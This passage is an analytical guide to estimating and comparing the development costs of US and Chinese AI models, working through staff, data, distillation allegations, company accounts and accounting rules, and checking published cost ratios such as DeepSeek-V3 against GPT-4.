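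*It's All Training* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It reports using 16,044 H100-hours on a synthetic training dataset, but only 6,145 of those went into the final version. It divides the 6,145 equally among the four models trained on the dataset, or about 1,540 hours each. Dividing all the hours, including the exploratory work, would have assigned each model about 4,010.

### Staff

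Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* examined: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This range includes equity, the company shares that employees receive as part of their pay. Without equity, the range was roughly 19% to 33%. The figures cover researchers, engineers and their managers, but not the people who run the data centres.

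The study multiplied the number of contributors named in each model's paper by the share of their time they spent on it, their pay and the length of the project. The share of time was the least certain input, ranging from 5% to 80% of a full-time job with a median of 20%. Total pay ranged from $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. At the medians, GPT-4's 284 contributors amount to about 57 full-time people, who would cost $19 million a year. Staff made up the largest share of the cost for Gemini, partly because its paper named 941 contributors and partly because Google's own chips made the hardware cheap.

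Applying these percentages to the grossed-up figure for V3 would be a mistake, because they come from totals in which experiments used at most a few times as much computing as the final run. If experiments used more than that, the same payroll would be a smaller share of the total. The percentages are also based on American pay data.

Multiplying headcount by pay avoids both problems. Payroll can cost as much as experiments. For example, 100 full-time staff for a year at the study's median pay would cost $33 million, more than the low estimate of V3's development compute. At a third of that pay, they would cost $11 million.

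Company accounts are a better source for a Chinese developer's staff costs than American salaries with an assumed discount. Epoch AI could separate staff costs from computing costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but not at Anthropic, so the two Chinese companies' staff costs are better documented. Its breakdown includes pay in shares, which an analyst should count for both countries or for neither. As with chips, calculating the cost once with the same pay rates for both countries and once with actual pay separates the effect of headcount from that of wages.

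### Bought, labelled and synthetic data

The 2024 study, like most published estimates, left out the cost of acquiring data. A developer may buy licences for text, pay people to write or grade answers, or generate examples with a model. The cost of generating synthetic data on the developer's own chips is already part of development compute, so adding it again would count it twice. Data generated by another company's model should be recorded as a fee.

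Even careful accounts often have small omissions of this kind. The GPU-hours in *It's All Training* exclude calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote training examples for the smaller models that generated the dataset. The Allen Institute generated its synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, so taxpayers probably paid for at least part of it.

Where a developer gives no figure for data, as DeepSeek didn't for V3, the entry should be "unknown" and not zero.

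### Distillation and costs borne by others

US agencies allege that Chinese developers avoided much of the cost of data and research by distilling American models. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory on 8 September 2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies call distillation the core of how these companies build models and object that V3's $5.6 million excludes the cost of data obtained this way. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the agencies' estimate that the companies had extracted capabilities "worth billions".

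The White House's Michael Kratsios had already made the claim about cost in April, when he said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. It also called distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method", which AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

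China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that is common among developers everywhere (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that US companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models (Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology (The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*).

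The agencies are right that V3's figure excludes the cost of distilled data, but it excludes the cost of all other data too. Distillation from American models also probably contributed little to V3's pre-training. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's organised campaigns began in late 2024, and V3 came out that December after about two months of training. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include intentionally. DeepSeek's account covers only the base model, so it does not rule out the use of American models' output in later training.

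For later Chinese models, the missing fees were probably small compared with other costs. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged about 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. If the answers to MiniMax were that long, 13 million of them would cost $3.25 million at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged in April. That is about 2% of MiniMax's $141 million for development compute.

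The output may have been worth far more to its users than it cost, because it can replace experiments and expert-written examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can train on the answer repeatedly. In a 2024 academic project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models (NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

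Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, pointed Osmonbekov to methods of calculating attention that need less computation, which Chinese laboratories developed because they had less computing power. Neither side has published a test that separates these causes, such as training the same model with and without the disputed data.

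Whether to include a cost that someone else bore depends on what the analyst wants to measure. For a developer's actual spending, only the fees it paid count, even if the seller objects to how the developer used the product. To estimate what the model would have cost without help, the analyst should add the cost of replacing the borrowed answers with the developer's own experiments, expert labour or a stronger model. That added cost can only be a rough estimate and belongs on a separate line, as a subsidy would.

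Adding the American model's whole development cost would go too far, because OpenAI and Anthropic built their models for their own customers and would have spent the money anyway. An analyst who added it would also have to charge every US language model for the research on attention that Google published in 2017, and charge US developers for the techniques they take from DeepSeek's papers. A breach of terms may be wrong and may lead to damages, which would be a real cost, but it doesn't change how much computing the model took.

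### Discovery and repetition

People arguing over cheap Chinese models often confuse the cost of developing a training recipe with the cost of repeating it. Development includes the failed experiments that help show which methods work, and a developer repeating the recipe already knows those methods. V3's $5.6 million is close to the computing cost of repeating its recipe, while the $25 million to $58 million range includes an estimate for developing it.

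A fair comparison uses the same measure of cost for both developers. OpenAI's $5 billion of development compute is about 900 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but GPT-4.5's final run, at about $390 million, cost roughly 70 times as much as V3's. Even the second ratio is weak evidence of relative efficiency, because GPT-4.5 was a much larger model.

Followers should have less to discover for themselves, because they can read papers, study released models and avoid methods that have already failed. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of their computing. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. The support at MiniMax is weak because much of its higher share comes from Hailuo, its video model. Claude does not generate video, so distilling it could hardly have made Hailuo cheaper to develop.

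Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that learning from leaders has not removed the need for experiments, since both Chinese companies still spend far more on them than on final runs. It adds that leaders can also copy from followers, especially from open models. However, the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final runs doesn't show how much a follower saves in total. Z.ai spent about 4% as much on development compute as OpenAI did, and its final runs were smaller in almost the same proportion. Learning from others could have made both its experiments and its final runs cheaper without changing the ratio.

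## Comparing companies through their accounts

An analyst who starts from a training run has to guess at the related spending. Company accounts remove the need to guess because they cover everything a company spent in a period, but they seldom link any of it to a particular model. Companies also group their expenses differently, so an analyst has to sort them into the same categories before comparing them. Four categories are enough for most purposes: development compute, inference compute, staff and other expenses.

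### Sorting expenses into four lines

US companies usually group expenses by purpose, under headings such as cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Computing and salaries can appear under any of these headings. The sorting takes four steps:

1. Add the cost of revenue to the other operating expenses, and leave out interest and changes in the value of financial instruments.
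2. Collect the computing costs from every heading. Computing for users, whether or not they pay, is inference compute, and the rest is development compute.
3. Take staff costs from the notes to the accounts, and subtract them from the headings that contain them.
4. Treat whatever remains as other expenses.

The first step matters most for companies whose value is rising quickly. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but an operating loss of only $1.3 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Most of the difference is a $94.3 billion charge, mainly on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes gain value as Anthropic does, and accounting rules count the investors' gain as a loss for the company. Anthropic did not pay out this money, so it should not be counted in the cost of a model.

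Epoch AI sorted figures from the Hong Kong prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai into these lines and gave the page number for each, so its work is easy to check. For Anthropic, the source is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The totals below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and the split of computing is an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

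| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 142 | 183 | at least 1,200 | at least 5,930 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 | at most 1,140 | at most 3,020 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | in the line below | in the line below |
| Other | 86 | 48 | about 970 | about 8,030 |
| All expenses | 314 | 312 | about 3,300 | about 16,980 |
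| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 1,163 | 16,286 |

The first half of 2025 is the only period that Z.ai and Anthropic share in the table. In those six months, Anthropic spent at least 6.5 times as much as Z.ai on development compute. Comparing Anthropic's newest column with Z.ai's only one would give a ratio of 32, mostly because Anthropic's spending grew fivefold in a year.

MiniMax's column covers nine months, so it should be compared with nine months of Anthropic's spending. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic spent $14.4 billion (329%) more on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Its spending in those months of 2025 was therefore about $4.4 billion, or 24 times the $180 million that MiniMax spent on development and inference compute together.

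### MiniMax and Z.ai

Z.ai's total expenses over six months were almost the same as MiniMax's over nine. Per month, Z.ai spent nearly twice as much as MiniMax on development compute and more than twice as much on staff. MiniMax spent 72 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, compared with 33 cents at Z.ai. This may be partly because Z.ai installs many of its models on customers' machines, where the customer pays for the computing.

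Staff made up 25% of the combined cost of staff and development compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are slightly below the range of 29% to 49% that the 2024 study of training costs found for staff when it included equity. Staff who worked on models must account for an even smaller share, because the accounts' staff costs also cover sales and administration.

The residual line needs careful interpretation because it contains every cost the analyst could not assign to another line. At MiniMax it is larger than the staff line. At Z.ai it probably includes depreciation on the company's own computing equipment, which the development compute figure leaves out. That depreciation belongs in one of the compute lines, so Z.ai's actual gap with Anthropic was somewhat smaller than 6.5-fold.

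Comparing overlapping periods can reveal mistakes. In their study of final runs, Denain and Wu used $141 million as MiniMax's development compute for a twelve-month period, but the table shows $142 million for nine of those months. Spending over the full twelve months cannot be lower than spending over nine of them, so at least one figure is wrong or uses a narrower definition. For Z.ai, they used $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025. The table shows $183 million for the second half of that period, which leaves only $33 million for the first. Spending may have grown more than fivefold between the two halves, but mismatched definitions or dates seem at least as likely. If the twelve-month totals are too low, the two companies' final runs were an even smaller share of their development compute than Denain and Wu estimated.

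### Anthropic

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This includes fees to cloud companies, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This is a minimum because the calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as computing. If part of it paid for customer support, for example, more of the computing bill must have gone to development.

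The estimate is only as reliable as Anthropic's division of computing costs between serving customers and everything else. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. A different rule could move billions of dollars from one expense line to another, as the third-quarter figures show.

In that quarter, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5.0 billion of this was for capacity under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term capacity costs twice as much per chip-hour, so that it provides 34% of Anthropic's chip-hours for 51% of the money,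 and that serving users also takes 34% of the chip-hours. If Anthropic assigns every activity the same average cost per chip-hour, inference compute is $3.3 billion and development compute is $6.6 billion. If it instead assigns the short-term contracts to serving users, because their demand made the contracts necessary, inference compute rises to $5.0 billion and development compute falls to $4.9 billion, even though the chips are used in the same way.

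For the same reason, a rise in this line does not reliably measure growth in computing. Part of the third quarter's increase came from higher prices. Anthropic also records the expense when capacity becomes available to it, so the line includes the cost of idle chips.

Anthropic's accounts also do not separate its staff's different uses of Claude. When engineers use it to write research code, the computing supports development, even though the chips are running a finished model, whereas sales staff's use is an ordinary office expense. The $5.93 billion is therefore the minimum for development and internal use combined, and development compute alone could be lower.

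An analyst also cannot work out the cost of a single model from the $5.93 billion total. Renting the compute for a final run below 10²⁶ operations, the size that produced most of the year's Claude models, would have cost up to about $160 million. Even ten runs at that cost would account for only 27% of the total. The rest paid for larger runs, experiments, internal use, and work on models that Anthropic has yet to release or never will.

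The "other" line is large partly because customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic counts these fees as an expense. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), such fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. A developer that reported only the money it received after fees would have lower revenue and expenses but the same profit. An analyst comparing total expenses should therefore either remove partner fees or check that both companies report them the same way.

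### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, which again includes large charges for changes in the value of financial instruments.

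These figures are not enough to fill in the four lines. The most useful detail is that OpenAI paid about half of its costs, some $17 billion, to Microsoft. Much of that must have been for computing, but this computing was for both training and serving users, and Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI buys computing from other suppliers too, so its computing bill could be higher or lower than its payments to Microsoft. These accounts support only a comparison of total expenses, and OpenAI's were 2.7 times Anthropic's in 2025.

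Microsoft both supplies computing to OpenAI and invests in it. Anthropic has similar relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An investor might sell computing cheaply to a company it partly owns, or charge the full price and provide the money to pay for it. In both cases, the accounts record the agreed price, which may differ from what an unrelated customer would pay. MiniMax and Z.ai may have similar arrangements, so the analyst should check the related-party notes for every company in the comparison.

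### How far a press-based estimate missed

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, outsiders had to estimate its spending from leaks. Epoch AI started from a December 2025 report in The Information, which described an "optimistic" company projection of $4.5 billion in revenue for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Together, these gave total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI counted the reported $4.1 billion in training costs as development compute. It put inference compute at $2.7 billion, because a reported gross margin of 40% implies that the other 60% of revenue was spent on serving customers.

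Anthropic's prospectus reports 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, so its expenses were about $12.65 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports the same total, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure.

| 2025, $ billion | Epoch AI's estimate | Prospectus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 4.59 | 0.09 |
| Computing | 6.8 | 7.33 | 0.53 |
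| Staff and other | 2.9 | 5.32 | 2.42 |
| All expenses | 9.7 | 12.65 | 2.95 |

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total expenses was 23% too low, but its estimate of computing expenses was only 7% too low. Most of the error was in other expenses, and much of it may come from a difference in what the two totals include. The total in the prospectus includes $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a class action over pirated books. Epoch AI did not specify whether its estimate included the settlement. Without the settlement, Anthropic's expenses were $11.15 billion, and the estimate was 13% too low.

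EBITDA excludes depreciation and amortisation by definition, and many companies also remove share-based pay from the version they show investors. Epoch AI aimed to include share-based pay for all three companies, but for Anthropic it could only use the figure reported in the press. These omissions could explain some of the remaining gap. Spending in the last weeks of the year could also explain some of it, because the loss was still a projection when The Information reported it.

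The settlement also shows that the right category for a large expense can depend on the question. An investor would treat it as a one-off legal cost, but an analyst estimating the cost of Claude's training data has good reason to count it as a late payment for books. At $1.5 billion, it was nearly five times MiniMax's total expenses for nine months.

Epoch AI had expected its figures to be close to the final ones because the leak came so near the end of the year, but its total was still off by almost $3 billion. Although one estimate for one company does not give a general margin of error, an estimate from an older or less detailed leak should have a wider margin.

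### Accounting rules that move costs

US companies follow US accounting standards, while Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong usually follow international standards or Hong Kong's nearly identical ones. Under the two sets of rules, the same spending can appear on different lines of the accounts or in different years.

US accounting rules generally require a company to count research and development as an expense when it occurs, with some exceptions for software. International rules require the same for research, but a company must capitalise development costs once it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. Capitalising means recording the spending as an asset and spreading its cost over later years.

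Suppose a developer finishes a $100 million training run at the end of June and expects to use the model for two years. If it expenses the run, that year's accounts show the full $100 million. If it capitalises the run, they show only $25 million, with $50 million the next year and $25 million in the last. An analyst can remove the difference with figures from the notes:

*development spending = development expense + newly capitalised development costs − amortisation of costs capitalised earlier*

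For the run above, this gives $100 million in the first year under either treatment.

**Leases.** The difference in lease accounting is more likely to matter because developers rent so much of their computing. Suppose a developer leases chips for three years at $100 million a year, paid at the end of each year, and its borrowing rate is 10%. If US rules class the contract as an operating lease, the developer reports an expense of $100 million each year.

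International rules treat almost any lease of more than a year as a purchase on credit. The developer records an asset worth $249 million, the present value of the three payments, and reports depreciation of $83 million a year. It also reports interest of $25 million in the first year, $17 million in the second and $9 million in the third. The total expense over the three years is $300 million under both methods. But interest is not an operating expense, so the developer using international rules appears to spend 17% less on the same chips. To correct this, the analyst should add interest on computing leases back to the compute lines.

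The correction applies only where the developer leases particular machines. If a cloud company can choose which of its chips to use, the contract is usually for a service, and its cost is an ordinary expense under both sets of rules.

US rules also have a category called finance leases, which works much like the international method. Anthropic's prospectus lists operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments separately, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). EBITDA excludes both depreciation and interest, so the more chips Anthropic holds under finance leases, the more of its computing costs an estimate based on EBITDA will miss. Its five-year leases of Google's chips from Broadcom alone come to about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, but their effect on the estimate depends on how Anthropic classifies them.

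**Share-based pay.** Under both sets of rules, a company values shares when it grants them to staff and spreads that value over the period in which the staff earn them. The expense is real because existing shareholders give up part of the company, but no cash leaves the business. Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that excludes it. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The rest of the difference between the two figures, roughly $1.1 billion, is share-based pay.

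Comparing one company's adjusted expenses with another's full expenses would therefore be a serious mistake. Even full expenses can mislead when a company's value rises quickly, since staff may receive shares worth many times the recorded cost. The timing of expenses can also mislead, because some private US companies grant shares that staff receive only after a stock market listing. These companies record no expense for the shares until they list, and then record several years' worth at once. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If it granted shares on such terms, its fourth-quarter accounts will include pay for work on much older models.

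A commitment to buy computing in future is not yet an expense. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. The total is 48 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. The capacity it has not yet received played no part in training the models released this year.

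The total can also change without any change in computing. A week earlier it was $895.4 billion. National Law Review notes that this figure excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under arrangements with no fixed commitment. Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. Its deal with SpaceXAI, for example, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. A commitment is useful evidence of how much computing a developer expects to need, but it should not be listed in the same column as another developer's expenses.

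### Why group capital expenditure cannot be assigned to a model

The largest figures in comparisons between the two countries come from big technology groups. In 2025, the leading cloud companies, most of them American, had capital expenditure of roughly $400 billion, while China's leading internet companies had about $57 billion. Neither total measures what AI models cost, so the sevenfold gap is not the difference in model costs between the two countries.

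Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent many of their chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and use many others to run their own products. Some of the spending is on buildings and power connections for capacity that will open years later. Amazon's total also includes spending on warehouses.

The national totals also do not match spending on each country's models. When a US cloud company buys chips and rents them to a Chinese developer abroad, the purchase counts as American capital expenditure, even though it supports Chinese models. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai are not among the big internet companies, so the Chinese total leaves out any chips they buy themselves. It includes chips they rent from those companies, but only in the year the companies bought them.

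Some equipment is missing from both totals because a company set up for the purpose buys it. One such arrangement, Big Sky, raised $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October, according to Hindustan Times. The technology groups' capital expenditure does not include these chips, and their cost enters Anthropic's accounts only gradually, through its lease costs.

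A group could still allocate part of its spending to model development. It would begin with all the AI equipment in use during the year, not just the equipment it bought that year, and work out the yearly cost of owning and running it. It would then divide that cost according to who used the chips:

*development compute = yearly cost of AI equipment in use × share not rented to customers × share of the remaining chip-hours spent on development*

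If a hypothetical group's AI servers cost $100 billion to buy, then at Epoch AI's charge of 24% a year for depreciation and capital, they cost $24 billion a year before electricity and other running costs. If the group rents out half of the chip-hours and uses 40% of the rest for development, its development compute costs $4.8 billion a year, less than 5% of the purchase price. That figure falls to $2.2 billion if the group rents out 70% and uses 30% of the rest for development, and rises to $10.1 billion if it rents out 30% and uses 60% of the rest.

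Outsiders rarely know either share, so the uncertainty is nearly fivefold even when they know exactly what the servers cost. The suppliers' accounts are little help. capefearadvisors found that Google's filings included its contract with Anthropic only in a total for all cloud customers, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Records of chip-hours by activity would settle the question, and a group that charges its own departments for computing probably has them.

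Estimating a single model's share of development compute would require adding up the chip-hours that the group recorded for that model's experiments and final run. It would also require a rule for dividing up research that serves several models. Without such records, the safest use of group capital expenditure is to compare how much computing capacity companies are building, after removing warehouses and other unrelated assets from each company's total.

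## Testing published comparisons and stating how uncertain they are

Readers usually meet development costs as a finished ratio in a news story. Five steps are enough to check most such ratios:

1. Find the original source of each figure, because news reports often repeat a number without its conditions.
2. Write down the cost boundary and price basis of each figure.
3. Convert both figures to the narrower boundary. Going the other way means guessing at experiments, staff and data.
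4. Match the dates and abilities of the models, or adjust for the differences.
5. Give the answer as a range, and name the input that does most to widen it.

If one figure has no stated boundary and no other evidence can supply one, the check ends at the second step.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025 many commentators compared V3's $5.6 million with $100 million for GPT-4, an 18-fold gap. The $100 million figure dates from April 2023, when Sam Altman was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost that much and replied that it had cost more. He did not specify which costs this covered.

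Based on the leaked chip-hours, renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $38 million, roughly seven times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The published ratio was therefore too high by a factor of about 2.6, before adjusting for the models' different dates.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. Over time, developers learn to reach the same ability with less training compute, through better algorithms or data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress. The adjustment for it is:

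*cost at the later date = older run's cost ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(months between releases ÷ 12)*

The usual figure for the yearly gain, threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At a threefold yearly gain, GPT-4's ability would have cost about a seventh as much after 21 months, or $5.6 million, which is also V3's cost. The paper's 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a 3- to 18-fold reduction over those 21 months.

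A newer estimate is twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in the amount of computing, so comparing them shows how much ability computing alone adds. The researchers attributed the rest of the industry's progress to better recipes. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain per year, which would make a model with GPT-4's ability about 23 times cheaper to train after 21 months. Among the models with the best recipes of their time, the gain was ninefold.

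These rates are very uncertain. Ho and Denain's team got yearly gains from 1-fold to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, which would make GPT-4's ability at least 128 times cheaper to reach by the time of V3. A commenter on its forum version objected that this result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of those two models are widely believed to have used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a large improvement.

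Efficiency may also not improve at a smooth yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Both advances were public before GPT-4's release, so they could not have made V3 cheaper than GPT-4. The same study found much smaller gains for small training runs than for large ones.

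A range of threefold to ninefold is reasonable for V3. It includes both central estimates by Ho and colleagues and excludes the higher rates that depend on a few inefficient models.

#### Counting hardware progress once

Both teams measured efficiency in arithmetic operations, so their rates exclude the benefit of faster or cheaper chips. The $38 million figure already includes that benefit, because it is based on converting GPT-4's A100-hours to H100-hours. Dividing it again to allow for better chips would count hardware progress twice. Using a yearly fall in dollar costs would do the same, since that rate combines hardware and software progress.

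The Stanford AI Index's $79 million figure for GPT-4 uses rental prices for the older chips, so an analyst who starts from it needs to adjust for both hardware and software. Applying a rate measured in operations to a cost based on chip-hours also assumes that both runs did about the same amount of useful arithmetic per H100-equivalent hour.

#### Matching ability

V3 is a stronger model than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek's report describes it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97. Their formula converts such a difference into computing:

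*computing needed with the same recipe = original computing × exp(difference in score ÷ 0.168)*

Reaching GPT-4o's score with GPT-4's recipe would have taken 2.8 times as much computing as GPT-4 used, and reaching Claude's would have taken 9 times as much. The table starts from GPT-4's cost of $38 million and gives the expected cost of reaching each level of ability in December 2024.

| Yearly efficiency gain | GPT-4's ability | GPT-4o's ability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability |
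|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $5.6 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| Sixfold | $1.7 million | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| Ninefold | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $7.3 million |

V3's actual cost of $5.6 million is near the middle of the values in the two right-hand columns. At a sixfold gain, V3 cost slightly more than expected if it was as capable as GPT-4o, and about a third as much as expected if it matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the cost gap between V3 and GPT-4 is therefore what 21 months of progress would produce anyway, so comparing the two can't show whether DeepSeek was more efficient than the leading developers of its time.

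Comparing V3 with a model released closer to it is a better test. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3 and used 11 times as many chip-hours to train it. If efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, adjusting for those five months leaves a gap of 5 to 7 times, assuming the two models are equally capable. This is evidence that DeepSeek was efficient, though Llama 3.1 is one of the models the forum commenter described as inefficient.

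Ability scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on a rescaled version of the same index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. An analyst interested in one use should compare models with similar ability at that use.

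### Three claims from 2026

#### "One-tenth as much to train"

Leading Chinese models may cost roughly one-tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to estimates by the bank UBS reported in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026), published on the technology site TechNode on 27 July. *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* (Zhang, 2026) traces the figure to a media briefing by Xiong Wei, a UBS analyst who cited data compiled by the bank. Neither article gives the models, the method or the costs included. They also describe the foreign models differently, as "comparable overseas systems" in Li's article and "top overseas peers" in Zhang's.

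This claim concerns training cost, but Xiong has used similar fractions for other costs. In December 2025, Xiong put the capital expenditure of China's leading internet companies at about one-tenth that of their US peers (Liu, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). By September 2026, Xiong said that research and development at some Chinese developers may cost less than 10% as much as at foreign ones (Zhang, *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*). Lucia (2026), in *Better models aren't enough*, reported the same briefing as being about what some leading models cost to develop. All three ratios could be right, but none is evidence for the others.

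The one-tenth figure is plausible for some final training runs. Most of the 2026 Claude models took at most about ten times as many operations to train as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the gap may be larger for Anthropic's biggest models. Xiong attributed part of the cost gap to the smaller size of Chinese models and more of it to better algorithms and engineering. A smaller model is evidence of efficiency only if it is as capable as the larger one, and the articles do not explain how UBS matched models by capability. The claim is best treated as an analyst's estimate for an unnamed group of models.

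#### "23 times less"

In May, SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* said that users could barely tell the two countries' best models apart, and that China had spent "23 times less money to get there". SAN named no source for the figure, which almost certainly comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That report put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23.1. A month before SAN's article, the headline of The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) had already presented this ratio as China "spending 23 times less".

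The original figure measures money that investors put into AI companies, including many that train no large models, rather than spending or training cost. It leaves out what Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue. Stanford HAI warns that private investment understates China's total, because Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Even as a comparison of investment, the ratio depends on the category and period. For generative AI alone, the 2025 figures are $163.6 billion and $1.5 billion, a ratio of about 110. For all private AI investment from 2013 to 2025, the figures are $757.3 billion and $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than 6. None of these figures can show what a model cost to develop.

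#### "Up to 100x"

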